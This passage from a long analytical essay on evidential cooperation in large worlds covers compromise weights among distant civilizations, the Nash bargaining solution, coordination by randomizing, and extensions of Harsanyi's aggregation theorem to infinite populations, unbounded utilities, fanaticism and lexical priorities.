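| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.970, 0.970, 0.485 | 37% |

If both agents used the average weights, the utilities would be (1.333, 1.333, 0.667). Party 3 also loses from the mismatch, even though both agents give it the same weight, because each agent puts so much into one of the other parties. Moderate differences between the agents' weights do little harm, and halving the difference reduces the loss to about a quarter. The percentages would be the same if a million agents used each set of weights.

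A mistake that all the agents share has a different effect. If both agents overlooked party 3 and used the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the utilities would be (1.414, 1.414, 0), which is Pareto optimal but leaves party 3 with nothing. For every party to gain, the weights therefore have to be accurate as well as shared.

### Choosing a rule that others will choose

Agents who reason alike can end up with different weights even if none of them favours her own goals. Suppose two agents both weight value systems by how many supporters each system has nearby. Agent 1's society is divided 50:30:20 among the three parties, and agent 2's is divided 30:50:20. Their decisions correlate perfectly, since each would have chosen the other's weights in the other's place, but they arrive at the different compromise utility functions in the first row of the table. They would do better with a procedure that corrects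 for where they live. If both knew that the two kinds of society were equally common, they could work out the average weights without communicating.

The agents also need to choose the same procedure, so it helps if one procedure is a focal point. Drivers can rely on convention to choose a side of the road, but Oesterheld notes that civilizations that have never met share no conventions, so their focal points have to stand out for reasons that agents anywhere could discover. An agent who expects others to use such a procedure has a reason to use it too, even if their decisions don't correlate with hers.

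Treutlein considers the Nash bargaining solution a good candidate because it is simple and several independent arguments support it. One argument uses an axiom called multilateral stability, which requires that if some parties' utilities are fixed at the agreed levels and the remaining parties bargain again over what is left, they should reach the same result. Only the Nash solution satisfies this axiom together with Pareto optimality, equal treatment of the parties and independence from the choice of units and zero points.

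Another argument comes from a model of haggling in which two parties take turns making offers and each refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks. As this risk approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. A civilization could therefore discover the rule by thinking about fair division or by studying how negotiators behave.

Treutlein also reports that his Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but he acknowledges that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first. The paper counts also seem like weak evidence because researchers on Earth read each other's work, unlike distant civilizations. Treutlein expects others to find the same axioms, but he describes this as a judgment of psychological plausibility, without a game-theoretic proof.

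In some games, agents lose little by choosing different rules. In the game with Alice and Bob, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give Bob's utility weights of 1.92 and 2.01. If one agent used the first weight and the other used the second, Alice would lose about 0.002 units of utility compared with both using the average of the two, and Bob would lose nothing. But if one agent used the Nash weight and the other used equal weights, Alice would lose about 0.21 units, roughly a sixth of what she gains under the Nash solution. The Nash solution also varies continuously with the attainable outcomes and the disagreement point, so small errors in estimating these don't cause large changes in the utilities it selects.

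### When the objective does not say who should act

So far, each agent has been able to maximize her part of the shared objective without predicting what the others will do. This no longer works if utilities are not additively separable. For example, if a party cares only about the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whether working on a proof helps that party depends on whether another civilization finds one.

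In an invented version, 20 civilizations would each find a proof if they tried. The first proof adds 100 to the shared objective, and each attempt uses resources that could have added 5. The net gain is highest, at 95, if exactly one civilization tries, but the shared objective doesn't determine which one. If they all reason alike and either all try or none do, the net gain is 0.

They can do much better by randomizing. If each civilization independently tries with a probability of about 15%, there is a 96% chance that at least one finds a proof, and the expected total is about 81. Oesterheld makes the same point about an election in a country of superrational citizens. If they all stay home because voting takes time and a single vote is unlikely to matter, an unpopular minority may win, so each citizen should vote with some probability.

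Randomizing works less well in Platonia five, a game Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter. A trillionaire writes to 20 people, each of whom may reply or not. If exactly five reply, each of them gets $1 billion, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The players can't communicate or share the prize afterwards.

The natural shared objective is the total amount of money, which is $5 billion if exactly five people reply and zero otherwise. Maximizing it requires exactly five replies, which the players already knew. If they all reply with the same probability p, the chance of exactly five replies is

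15,504·p⁵·(1 − p)¹⁵,

where 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five people out of 20. This is highest at p = 1/4, where it is about 20%, so each player has a 5% chance of winning. Perfect coordination would give each player a 25% chance.

The players could achieve this if each letter had a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. Before turning the letter over, each could decide to reply only if her number is from 1 to 5. Those five numbers are an obvious choice, whereas nobody would expect others to choose 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12. Once the players see their numbers, nobody has a reason to break the rule if the others follow it, since a sixth reply would win nothing.

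Distant civilizations don't have numbered letters, but differences in their circumstances may serve the same purpose. Oesterheld observes that when someone asks for a window to be opened, people expect the person closest to it to get up. Similarly, the 20 civilizations could adopt the rule that a civilization should work on the proof only if its costs of doing so are among the lowest 15%. On average, as many civilizations would try as under the random rule, and they would be the ones with the lowest costs. But each would need to know how its costs compare with the others'.

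Agents may need little coordination to pursue some values that aren't separable. An average utilitarian, for example, cares about the average well-being, A, of all N beings in the universe. Adding a being with well-being w changes that average by (w − A)/(N + 1). As long as the compromise has little effect on A and N, agents can treat these changes as separate contributions and need to agree only on rough estimates of A and N.

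An agent with separable values might want to leave other kinds of values out of the compromise, but Oesterheld's objection to using a biased scale to exclude parties applies here too.

### Heuristics and what they lose

According to CLR's post, an ideal reasoner would set the weights so that everyone gains equally if all agents use them, and then maximize the weighted sum. This would require predicting what agents in every kind of world will do with given weights, including their mistakes, and adjusting the weights to compensate. The post advises people not to attempt this. Oesterheld thinks a formal solution is neither necessary nor sufficient in practice, because ordinary intuitions about fairness are enough for most negotiations and we can't formally describe even our own goals, let alone those of distant agents.

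He suggests several heuristics instead:

- If a resource is only mildly useful to you but very valuable to other prominent value systems, use it for them.
- In any decision, serve the prominent value systems that have the most at stake.
- If about equally many cooperators support each side of an issue, don't work for either side. He quotes Toby Ord's proposal that charities for and against gun control cancel out some of their funds and give the money to a cause that both consider good.
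- Give extra attention to rare opportunities to help values that are usually hard to serve, since their supporters would otherwise have little reason to take part.
- Check whether cooperators with other values would plausibly reach the same decision, which guards against biased weights.

CLR's post proposes a longer procedure. One starts with the value systems found on Earth, weighted by how many supporters are seriously interested in ECL and how influential they are. One then corrects these weights for historical accidents, for example with surveys of moral intuitions. After that, one asks supporters what would help them most, modifies projects to reduce conflicts with other values, and chooses the work for which one has the greatest comparative advantage over other people who take ECL seriously. If several projects qualify, one chooses among them at random, with probabilities based on the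 weights.

According to the post, simple rules, such as helping others when it takes little effort, produce gains that are "far from maximal". In the square-root model with q = 50%, each player in a full compromise spends half of their resources on the other type, which raises expected utility by 41%. If all players spent 1% on the other type, expected utility would rise by 9.5%, almost a quarter as much, and if they spent 10%, it would rise by 26%. When returns diminish this quickly, a cautious rule achieves a substantial share of the gains from full compromise.

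A more serious problem is that simple rules may not benefit everyone. Suppose each agent who works on a popular project adds 10 units of utility for common values and takes 1 unit from rare values. Five of the hundred agents could instead add 30 units each for rare values. If the rule is only to increase the total, all hundred may choose the popular project, and rare values lose 100 units. If the rule is to increase the total as much as possible, those five help rare values instead, so common values still gain 950 units and rare values gain 55.

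CLR's post warns in particular that people may not follow the heuristic they think they are following. Supporters of unusual values might work on popular projects in the hope that other agents will look carefully for ways to help unusual values. But if they never look for such opportunities themselves, they have little reason to expect others to do so. Similarly, someone who promises to study a rare value system if five die rolls in a row come up six, but would not actually do it, can't count on other agents to keep such promises. The post suggests that it is safer to concentrate on projects that serve several value systems, including one's own, although this gives less to values that share few goals with the rest.

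The post offers some reason for hope, since people who sincerely try to be impartial should be as likely to give a value system too much weight as too little. No value system would then be neglected on average, but the errors would still waste resources. In the example with three parties, the agents' weights were correct on average, yet all three parties ended up with less.

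## Infinitely many parties

All the estimates so far assumed finitely many parties, but many cosmological models that make ECL plausible contain infinitely many agents. Oesterheld cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called an infinite space the simplest and most popular model. A finite universe that expands and collapses forever could also produce infinitely many civilizations. Yet Oesterheld and Treutlein both assume finitely many agents in their calculations, even though Treutlein thinks that a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite.

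McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, give two further reasons to study infinite populations. Society may continue for infinitely many generations. And someone who doesn't know what the members of a finite group want may model each member as an infinite set of possible types.

Infinitely many agents can share a finite number of utility functions. If each agent holds one of twelve value systems, the compromise is a weighted sum of twelve functions, and Harsanyi's theorem applies as before, provided that each function has finite values in an infinite universe. But the weights may depend on how common each value system is, and we can't determine this by counting if each has infinitely many supporters. If values vary continuously, there are infinitely many utility functions too.

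### From a weighted sum to a linear function

*Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems* (Zhou, 1997) extended the theorem to societies of any size. If the individuals and the group have VNM utility functions, Pareto indifference holds exactly when the group's utility is a linear function of the list of individual utilities, plus a constant. Linear means that adding two lists adds their values, and multiplying a list by a number multiplies its value by that number. With Semistrong Pareto, the linear function is also non-negative, as in the finite case.

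The finite proof carries over except for the step from the function to individual weights. With n people, every list is a sum of n simpler lists, each with a nonzero utility for at most one person, so the n weights determine the whole function. An infinite list is generally not a finite sum of such lists, so the individual weights no longer determine the function's value for it.

The function is still additive in a limited sense. McCarthy and colleagues explain that if we divide the population into two groups, even infinite ones, the total value is the sum of one term for each group. Repeating the division extends this to any finite number of groups, but not to infinitely many.

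Zhou also writes the function as an integral over individuals, the continuous counterpart of a weighted sum, but only "under some regular conditions". An ordinary integral requires the weights of separate groups to add up even when there are infinitely many groups. If people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their utilities are bounded, this means the combined weight of everyone after the nth person must approach zero as n grows. The Pareto conditions don't guarantee this.

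### An average that ignores every finite group

Suppose infinitely many people stand in a line, with Ann at the front, and a council hands out concert tickets, each worth 1 unit of utility to the person who gets it. The council scores each option by the limit, as n grows, of the share of the first n people who get a ticket.

| Who gets a ticket | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Ann only | 0 |
| The first billion people | 0 |
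| Every tenth person | 0.1 |
| Everyone except Ann | 1 |
| Everyone | 1 |

This rule satisfies Pareto indifference and Semistrong Pareto. Its weights are finitely additive, meaning that they add up over finitely many separate groups but not necessarily over infinitely many. Each person and every finite group has weight zero, but the whole population has weight 1, so the population's weight cannot be calculated from the individual weights.

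The limiting average does not always exist. Suppose the first person gets a ticket, the next two don't, the next four do, the next eight don't, and so on. The share of people counted so far who have tickets keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Mathematicians have proved that some linear rules score every bounded list and agree with the limiting average wherever it exists. But the standard proof gives no way to calculate the scores, and different rules can give this pattern any score from one third to two thirds.

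The score also depends on the order of the line. If only the even-numbered people have tickets, the score is one half. If we rearrange the line so that two odd-numbered people stand before each even-numbered one, the score falls to one third, although the same people have tickets.

### Equal treatment or strong Pareto

The limiting average treats people equally in the limited sense that any two of them can swap places without changing the score. This property is finite anonymity, which *On Strongly-equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice* (2024) defines as the condition that relabeling finitely many people doesn't affect the ranking. Like anonymity for finitely many people, it presupposes a common unit of utility.

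Any council that satisfies Harsanyi's premises together with Semistrong Pareto and finite anonymity must likewise ignore individuals. Let the outcome without tickets have a value of 0, and let λ be the value of one ticket. By finite anonymity, λ is the same for everyone, and by linearity, n tickets are worth nλ. Semistrong Pareto excludes a negative λ. It also requires tickets for everyone to be worth at least as much as tickets for the first n people, and so at least nλ, for every n. No real number is that large if λ is positive, so λ is zero, and the council is indifferent between giving Ann a ticket and giving nobody one. This violates Strong Pareto, since Ann prefers the ticket and everyone else is indifferent.

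The conflict does not depend on linearity. As *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) recounts, Diamond found in 1965 that no continuous ranking of infinite lists satisfies both anonymity and the Pareto axiom. Basu and Mitra later proved that no real-valued function satisfies both, even with only two possible utility levels.

Unequal weights can satisfy Strong Pareto. If the ith person has weight 2⁻ⁱ, the weights add up to 1, and a gain to any one person raises the weighted sum. But Ann, the first person, has half of the total weight, the first ten people have 99.9%, and the 101st person has about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Other weights can be spread more widely, but at most a thousand people can each have at least a thousandth of the total. For any positive weights with a finite sum, some finite group has at least 99.9% of the total, and infinitely many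 people share the rest.

Economists use weights like these to discount the welfare of future generations, starting from the present. Distant civilizations have no agreed starting point, and if each numbers the others outwards from itself, they will all use different weights and miss out on gains from trade.

One could instead keep equal treatment and weaken the Pareto condition. Weak Pareto requires a preference only when everyone is better off, but the limiting average violates even this. Suppose the ith person gains 1/i units of utility. Everyone gains, but the average gain falls from about 0.0075 for the first thousand people to 0.000014 for the first million and approaches zero as more people are counted, so the limiting average does not change.

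Dubey and Mitra showed in 2011 that some real-valued function satisfies both finite anonymity and weak Pareto exactly when the possible utility levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, which have no lowest or highest member. For example, if utilities can only be 0, 1, 2 and so on, scoring each option by the lowest utility any party gets from it satisfies both. No real-valued function does so in Harsanyi's framework, because lotteries can give parties any expected utility between 0 and 1, and this range includes sequences such as ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ....

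Similarly, according to *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026), there must be finitely many levels of utility for an anonymous function to respect all improvements that reach a share of the population approaching 100%. The limiting average, however, reliably counts gains of at least a fixed size for a fixed positive share of the population.

### Rankings without a numerical score

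A group could rank options without giving them numerical scores. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) reports Svensson's 1980 proof that some complete rankings satisfy both Strong Pareto and finite anonymity. But later work showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly.

Equal treatment is even harder to achieve if infinitely many people can exchange labels. Permutation invariance requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when we relabel people in the same way in both. No complete ranking satisfies both this condition and Strong Pareto.

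To see why, suppose the population consists of three infinite groups: red, blue and green. The council can give tickets to all the red people or to all the blue people. Suppose it finds tickets for red at least as good as tickets for blue. Because the groups are infinite, we can relabel the population so that the red people take the places of the blue people, and the blue people take the places of the red people and one green person. Permutation invariance then implies that tickets for blue are at least as good as tickets for red and one green person, which are better than tickets for red alone by Strong Pareto. So tickets for blue are better than tickets for red, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument with red and blue exchanged shows that tickets for blue can't be at least as good as tickets for red either, so the council can't compare the two options.

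Under ECL, red and blue could stand for the supporters of two value systems. Suppose the compromise could give the same benefit either to every supporter of one system or to every supporter of the other. These conditions would rule out ranking one option above the other, or even ranking them as equally good.

### Infinitesimal weights

McCarthy and colleagues drop completeness and continuity and require only independence. An agent's utility then need not be a single real number. In one of their examples, a person finds fame and love only roughly comparable, and values either infinitely more than money. Three numbers represent each option: two different weighted averages of fame and love, and an amount of money. She finds one option better than another only if neither average is lower, and money matters only if the two options tie on both averages.

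They prove that, under Pareto indifference, the group's preferences are still a linear function of the individuals' preferences, whatever the size of the population. Strong Pareto makes the function strictly positive, so the group's utility rises whenever someone gains and no one loses. They also require that if one person can't compare two options and everyone else finds the first at least as good as the second, the group must not find the first at least as good. When all the conditions hold and the population is finite, one can choose individual utilities whose sum is the group's utility.

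This theorem doesn't assume that utilities are comparable between people, whereas the same researchers' result about ticket lotteries does. McCarthy and colleagues recommend the approach without comparisons for societies with heterogeneous values, and the parties in ECL also have heterogeneous values.

Without continuity, equal weights are compatible with Strong Pareto. In another example, infinitely many people each have the same infinitesimal weight, ε, which is greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. The whole population has a weight of 1. A ticket for Ann is then worth ε and a billion tickets are worth a billion ε, so each person's gain counts equally.

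Continuity fails because no finite number of tickets is worth as much as even a tiny chance of tickets for everyone. The council would prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of tickets for the whole line to a billion tickets for certain. This seems less extreme given that the expected number of tickets is infinite in the first case and a billion in the second.

A more serious problem is that the ranking is complete, so nobody can describe it explicitly. Suppose the council must choose between tickets for all odd-numbered people and tickets for all even-numbered people. Among the first n people, there is one more odd-numbered person if n is odd, and the two groups are equal in size if n is even. The council could therefore treat the options as tied or prefer tickets for the odd-numbered people by ε, and no fact about the people determines which is right. Agents who independently adopted infinitesimal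 weights would reach the same ranking only if they made infinitely many such choices the same way.

Ordinary addition works if only finitely many people have any chance of existing in each lottery, because everyone else contributes zero. This condition could hold for a universe that is certain to be finite and has finitely many possible sizes, but not for an infinite one.

### Weights by region

To get usable weights, agents could calculate each value system's share of the civilizations within a certain distance of some point, and then let that distance grow without limit. If space is infinite and roughly uniform on large scales, the choice of point makes no difference.

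But the shares depend on how the regions grow. Suppose the number of new civilizations doubles every epoch. Each civilization lasts ten epochs and cares mainly about survival in its first epoch and mainly about art in the other nine. If we count complete lifetimes, survival has a share of 10%. If we count everything up to a certain date, its share is about 50%, however late the date, because civilizations in their first epoch always make up about half of the total. Cosmologists face a similar difficulty, called the measure problem, when they try to assign probabilities in an eternally inflating universe.

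### Weights by type

Treutlein's model uses a prior over types of agent instead of counting civilizations. When there are many players, the model's test for whether a type gains doesn't depend on how many there are, so an agent in an infinite universe can still compare average gains and losses per player.

The difficulty is now in choosing the prior. The model needs the probability that another player has a given type, but ordinary probabilities can't give infinitely many numbered civilizations the same chance of being picked and still add up to 1. The prior must therefore be based on something else, such as a density per region or a theory of how values arise.

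Some theories of the universe need a probability measure to make predictions, and that measure could also supply the weights. For example, Oesterheld notes that modal realism, the view that every possible world exists, makes no predictions without further information about which agent in which world we are. But such a measure would only specify how likely we are to be in each agent's position, and we would still need a reason to give more influence to agents in likelier positions.

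In Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's economic version of weighting by type, Harsanyi's conclusion becomes an integral over consumers' preference types. Economists can estimate how common each type is from prices and market shares. But Harsanyi's theorem only implies that the group averages utilities using some distribution, which need not match the actual frequencies. Distant agents have no market data, and they would also have to agree that a type's frequency should determine its weight.

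### Dividing a continuum into cells

Treutlein thinks there is probably a continuum of agents with a continuum of value systems. He suggests that dividing them into finitely many types may approximately recover his model, but warns that the general case could raise qualitatively new problems.

One problem is that the parties' weights depend on where we draw the boundaries between cells. Suppose parties differ only in how many units of happiness they would give up for a unit of art, from 1 to 3. If we divide this range into equal cells and give each cell the same weight, parties who would give up more than 2 units get half of the total weight. We could equally well describe the parties by how much art they would give up for a unit of happiness, which ranges from 1/3 to 1. With equal cells on this scale, the same parties get only a quarter. Making the cells smaller doesn't remove the difference,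 so the agents need a measure over value systems before they divide those systems into cells.

Dividing a continuum of parties into cells works only if nearby parties have similar utility functions. Suppose instead that each party cares about only one exact shade of colour, and an agent can paint a planet in a single shade. With ten equally weighted shades, painting the planet satisfies a tenth of the parties, and with a thousand shades it satisfies a thousandth. In the continuum, every choice satisfies a share of zero, so all shades tie. If each party also likes shades close to its favourite, the results converge as the cells get smaller.

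### Would the conclusions of ECL survive?

Oesterheld expects a solution to the problems of infinite ethics to preserve most conclusions from the finite case, and Treutlein finds this plausible for his model, but neither derives it.

Correlated decisions may make one of these problems easier to handle. An act on Earth causes changes for only finitely many individuals. *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products* (Pivato, 2011) shows that, under certain conditions, one can compare options that differ for finitely many individuals by adding up utilities. But under a limiting average, the act has no value. Under ECL, the same decision is evidence about infinitely many other decisions, so it can affect the average if the correlated agents make up a positive share of the total. Oesterheld describes this as a case of what Nick Bostrom calls "class action", and is unsure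 whether it makes infinite ethics harder or is a step towards a solution.

The conclusions largely hold for infinitely many parties if there are finitely many value systems and everyone agrees on a positive share for each. The parties can evaluate outcomes by averages per region and use those shares to set finitely many weights. Each agent can still maximize her own part of the weighted sum.

The division of the gains is less secure because it depends on the choice of measure. In the example with survival and art, one way of counting gives survival a 10% share and the other gives 50%. Suppose two agents each divide one unit of resources between these two goals, with square-root returns and these shares as weights.

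| Weights on survival | Utility for survival | Utility for art |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents use 10% | 0.22 | 1.99 |
| One uses 10%, the other 50% | 0.82 | 1.70 |
| Both agents use 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If the agents count differently, they waste fairly little, since suitable shared weights would give both value systems only about 6% more utility. But survival gets more than six times as much utility if both agents use 50% as if both use 10%. So the case for mutual help seems fairly robust, but how much to do for a particular value system depends heavily on how the agents count.

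A compromise based on averages can also harm parties with a share of zero without lowering its score, so these parties have no reason to take part. This may rarely affect broad value systems, because any that arise with some fixed probability in each region of an infinite universe will almost certainly have a positive share. But if values form a continuum, every exact set of values may have a share of zero. A party can then rely on the compromise only to the extent that the compromise serves others with similar values.

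## Unbounded and infinite utilities

Infinity can disrupt a compromise even between a handful of parties, because it can enter through a single party's utility function. Parties can care without limit in different ways:

- Unbounded utility: every outcome has a finite utility, but there is always another outcome with a higher one.
- Infinite value: some outcome is worth infinitely much.
- Lexical priority: one good always comes first, and other goods only break ties.

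Unbounded utility is compatible with all of Harsanyi's premises, as long as each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes. Infinite value and lexical priority violate the VNM axioms.

### Utility without an upper bound

A total utilitarian may have an unbounded utility function, since there could always be one more happy being. This does not affect the theorem. *Measure of Morality* (2025), for example, states it for a setting in which every list of real numbers gives the utilities of some outcome. The proof only involves mixing lotteries, so the size of the utilities doesn't matter.

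The trouble lies in what the weighted sum recommends. Suppose a compromise covers Ann, whose utility is the number of paintings in the universe, and a thousand other parties, whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. An agent can either satisfy the thousand completely or abandon them for a project that has a probability p of producing N paintings. If Ann's weight is λ and the others have a combined weight of Λ, the weighted sum favours the project once

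λpN > Λ.

If everyone has a weight of 1 and the project has a one-in-a-million chance of success, any number above a billion paintings is enough. Cutting Ann's weight to a millionth raises the threshold to 10¹⁵ paintings, but for any positive weight, a large enough number of paintings leaves the other thousand parties with nothing.

Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* defines it as preferring a slim chance of an astronomical but finite value to the certainty of a modest one, and lists several philosophers who treat it as a reason to reject a theory. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, discusses the same problem for a rule that combines moral theories by their expected value. Fanaticism seems even harder to accept in a compromise, because the thousand parties lose everything for a gamble that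 only Ann wants.

Ann does not dominate every decision. If the chance of N paintings were never above 1/N, no project would be worth more than one expected painting, and her weight would determine her influence as usual. But an agent can rarely be confident that probabilities fall that quickly as N grows. Oesterheld's example of a hidden way to reprogram parts of the multiverse combines a small probability with enormous stakes. His heuristic of serving whichever values have the most at stake would favour Ann in such cases too.

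Ann has no best outcome, so we can't solve the problem by setting her worst outcome to 0 and her best to 1. Oesterheld notes that this method, range normalization, is impossible for unbounded utility functions like hers. Multiplying her utility function by a small constant doesn't help either, because a billionth of an unbounded function is still unbounded.

Lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes cause a further problem. In the St Petersburg lottery, a machine tosses a coin until it lands heads, and makes 2ᵏ paintings if this happens on toss k. The probability of this is 1/2ᵏ, so the expected number of paintings is

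½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ....

Suppose running a machine would give Ann an infinite expected utility. The group's expected weighted sum is then also infinite, however small Ann's positive weight. Now suppose the group can run the machine and also give the other parties a utility of either 1 or 0. Both options have an infinite expected sum, so the group can't use the sum to rank them, although Strong Pareto requires it to prefer the option that gives the others 1.

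Ann cannot assign the lottery a finite utility either. A shortened version that yields nothing after toss n has an expected utility of n. If she likes the full lottery at least as much as every shortened version, its utility must be at least n for every n, and no real number is that large.

In a discussion under the post *Why I'm a fanatic*, one participant argues that the case for independence extends to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries, and that this stronger axiom implies bounded utility. The opposing view is that a lottery whose expected value is higher than any result it can have is strange only because its mathematics is strange. Whatever you win is worth less than the expected value, so you will be disappointed and want to trade it away. This explains the disappointment, but a group choosing between two such lotteries still needs a way to compare them.

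### Infinite value on opposite sides

According to *On infinite ethics*, someone who thinks that saving ten times as many lives is ten times as important will find it natural to say that saving infinitely many is infinitely more important. This view can lead people to neglect all finite concerns.

Suppose Ann assigns infinite value to building a temple, while Bob considers the temple infinitely bad. If the agent builds it, the weighted sum is

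λ1·(+∞) + λ2·(−∞),

which is undefined. Changing the weights doesn't help, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity. The sum is undefined even if Ann's weight is a million times Bob's, or if the temple has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being built. Only a weight of zero avoids the problem, and that means ignoring one of them.

If Bob doesn't mind the temple, the sum is defined but useless for comparing options that have any chance of a temple. They all score +∞, so the group is indifferent between a certain temple and a one-in-a-trillion chance of one.

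If the temple's value to Ann were infinite, she would have to be indifferent too. This would violate independence as well as continuity. She prefers a temple to no temple, but mixing each half and half with a certain temple gives a certain temple and a 50% chance of one, which have the same infinite value. Most people who call something infinitely valuable would presumably still prefer the higher chance. Lexical priority describes them better, because under it they can compare chances and still refuse to trade the temple for anything else.

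### Lexical priorities

Suppose Ann first compares options by the probability of a temple, and considers the number of new hospitals only if the probabilities are equal. These two numbers describe each option for her. She prefers a 51% chance of a temple and no new hospitals, (0.51, 0), to a 50% chance of a temple and a million new hospitals, (0.5, 1,000,000).

These preferences violate continuity but satisfy the other VNM axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) recounts Melvin Hausner's 1954 proof that agents who violate only continuity still maximize expected utility, but their utilities are lists of numbers. The better option is the one with the larger number in the first entry where the two lists differ. A list with one entry is an ordinary VNM utility.

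Keeping only a party's top-ranked good in the compromise, as Oesterheld suggests, is often a good approximation because exact ties are rare under uncertainty. The compromise also satisfies his Assumption A. If Ann likes one lottery at least as much as another, that lottery's first entry is at least as high, so her term in the sum is at least as high.

But the approximation can ignore the only gains available from compromise. Suppose Bob's first priority is to prevent the temple and his second, like Ann's, is to build hospitals. Without a compromise, each spends all their money on the dispute, and the temple has a 50% chance of being built. If Ann's weight is higher than Bob's, the group builds the temple, which leaves Bob worse off than without a compromise; if Bob's is higher, the group prevents it, which leaves Ann worse off. With equal weights, the first entries add up to 1 whatever the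 group does, since one person's chance of success is the other's chance of failure. A compromise that omits hospitals therefore ranks building them equal to burning the money, though both people prefer the hospitals, which violates Strong Pareto.

Yet Ann and Bob would both prefer to toss a coin to decide about the temple and spend the money on hospitals. Toby Ord's proposal for opposing charities works the same way. When parties have lexical priorities, the cause they agree on may well be one of the goods that Oesterheld's approximation leaves out.

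### Adding lists instead of numbers

The theorem by McCarthy and colleagues that does not assume continuity or completeness still allows the hospitals to count, because it lets a group add lists of numbers instead of single utilities. With equal weights, the first entries in Ann's and Bob's lists, which are for the temple, cancel, so the hospital entries determine the group's ranking. If Ann's weight is twice Bob's, the first entries have a higher sum with a temple than without one. Unlike with infinite values, the sum is defined and the weights matter.

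More generally, McCarthy and colleagues show that an agent satisfies independence exactly when it maximizes an expected utility of this broader kind. Each utility can be written as a table of numbers in which each row works like one of Ann's lists, and one option is better than another only if it ranks higher in every row. They add that agents with complete preferences need only one row, and that continuity reduces the table to a single column, apart from a technicality. With both axioms, the utility is a single number, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

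In this more general setting, weights alone no longer determine the group's ranking. If Carol has an ordinary utility function from 0 to 1, a group that includes her and Ann must also decide where Carol's number belongs in the group's list.

| | Chance of a temple | Carol's utility | The group ranks this option first if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 51% | 0 | Ann's temple comes before Carol's utility |
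| Option 2 | 50% | 0.9 | It adds the two numbers |
| Option 3 | 0% | 0.91 | Carol's utility comes before Ann's temple |

All three rankings satisfy independence and can satisfy Strong Pareto, with hospitals as the last tie-breaker. But if Carol's utility comes first, the group follows her preference however small the difference is to her, whatever happens to the temple. Ann has the same advantage if the temple comes first. Ann's refusal to trade temples for hospitals doesn't commit the group to giving her temple priority over Carol's utility. Adding the two numbers seems the most promising choice for a bargain, since either party could decline a compromise that always puts the other first. Ann can accept the sum if her overall chance of a temple rises, even if the group sometimes gives up part of that chance for Carol's benefit.

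### Limiting a party's influence

Adding lists does not help with the paintings, because a party with unbounded utility satisfies continuity but can still outweigh everyone else within a single entry. Baker considers three responses to fanaticism: bounded value functions, different attitudes to risk, and normalization. A group could try versions of all three.

If Ann cares less and less about further paintings, so that her utility approaches a limit, the group can keep all of Harsanyi's premises. But if her utility is unbounded, the group can't impose a limit on it without violating Pareto indifference. Suppose her utility is N, the number of paintings, and the group replaces it with N/(N + 1,000), which never reaches 1. Ann is indifferent between 1,000 paintings for certain and a 10% chance of 10,000. The new function gives these options expected values of 0.5 and about 0.09, so the group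 prefers the first even if everyone else is also indifferent.

The group could instead cap how much Ann's expected utility counts. This satisfies Pareto indifference but violates independence, as does ranking lotteries by the product of expected gains. With a cap of 1, a coin toss for two paintings or nothing counts as much as two paintings for certain. The group also ignores Ann's gains above the cap, which violates Strong Pareto.

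Discounting small probabilities also violates independence, and it doesn't solve the problem. If the group squares the probability of the painting project, it treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in a trillion. With equal weights, this raises the threshold from a billion paintings to 10¹⁵, but Ann's utility can exceed that too.

Variance normalization works better. Suppose the project succeeds in one of every million possible outcomes, and Ann's utility is N in those outcomes and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is about N/1,000. Dividing by this gives the project an expected value of about 0.001, no matter how large N is. If each of the thousand other parties has a utility of 0 or 1 equally often, satisfying all of them is worth 2,000 on the new scale. For a fixed set of outcomes, this rule is a weighted sum and satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. However, Ann's weight changes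 whenever the set of possible outcomes changes, so the group no longer has one stable ranking for every situation. The method also fails for the St Petersburg lottery, whose variance is infinite.

The parties could also bargain over resources instead of utilities. Suppose each of the 1,001 parties controls an equal share, and the painting project's chance of success is proportional to what Ann spends on it. The project would then have about a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and the others would keep their own shares. This approach also works for infinite and lexical values, since nobody has to add utilities. But it gives up collective rationality, because a division of resources does not rank lotteries.

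Fixed shares can be very wasteful, though. Ann and Bob would spend theirs on the temple dispute, and neither would build hospitals. Parties who can communicate could avoid this by trading. Distant agents would have to work out which trades the parties would have made, which again requires knowing the parties' preferences.

### Leaving a party out

The most drastic remedy is to give a party with unbounded utility a weight of zero. This satisfies Pareto indifference and Semistrong Pareto, but not Strong Pareto, because the group ignores any gain that goes only to that party. Excluding parties with infinite or lexical values also restores the VNM axioms among the remaining members.

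Exclusion has a further disadvantage under ECL, as one of Oesterheld's examples shows. Many players stand in a line without knowing their positions. Each can either give $5 to the next player or take $2 for herself. If they all reason alike, a player who gives can expect $5 from the player before her, while one who takes gets only $2. A player can never repay the one before her, but if she excludes the next player, that is evidence that the player before her has excluded her.

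Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely exclude only agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all. Every superrational cooperator knows that this rule won't exclude her, so she loses nothing if others adopt it. A rule excluding parties with unbounded utilities is riskier, because those parties might reason that bounded parties never have enough at stake to matter, and exclude them in turn. Each group would then lose any help the other could have given.

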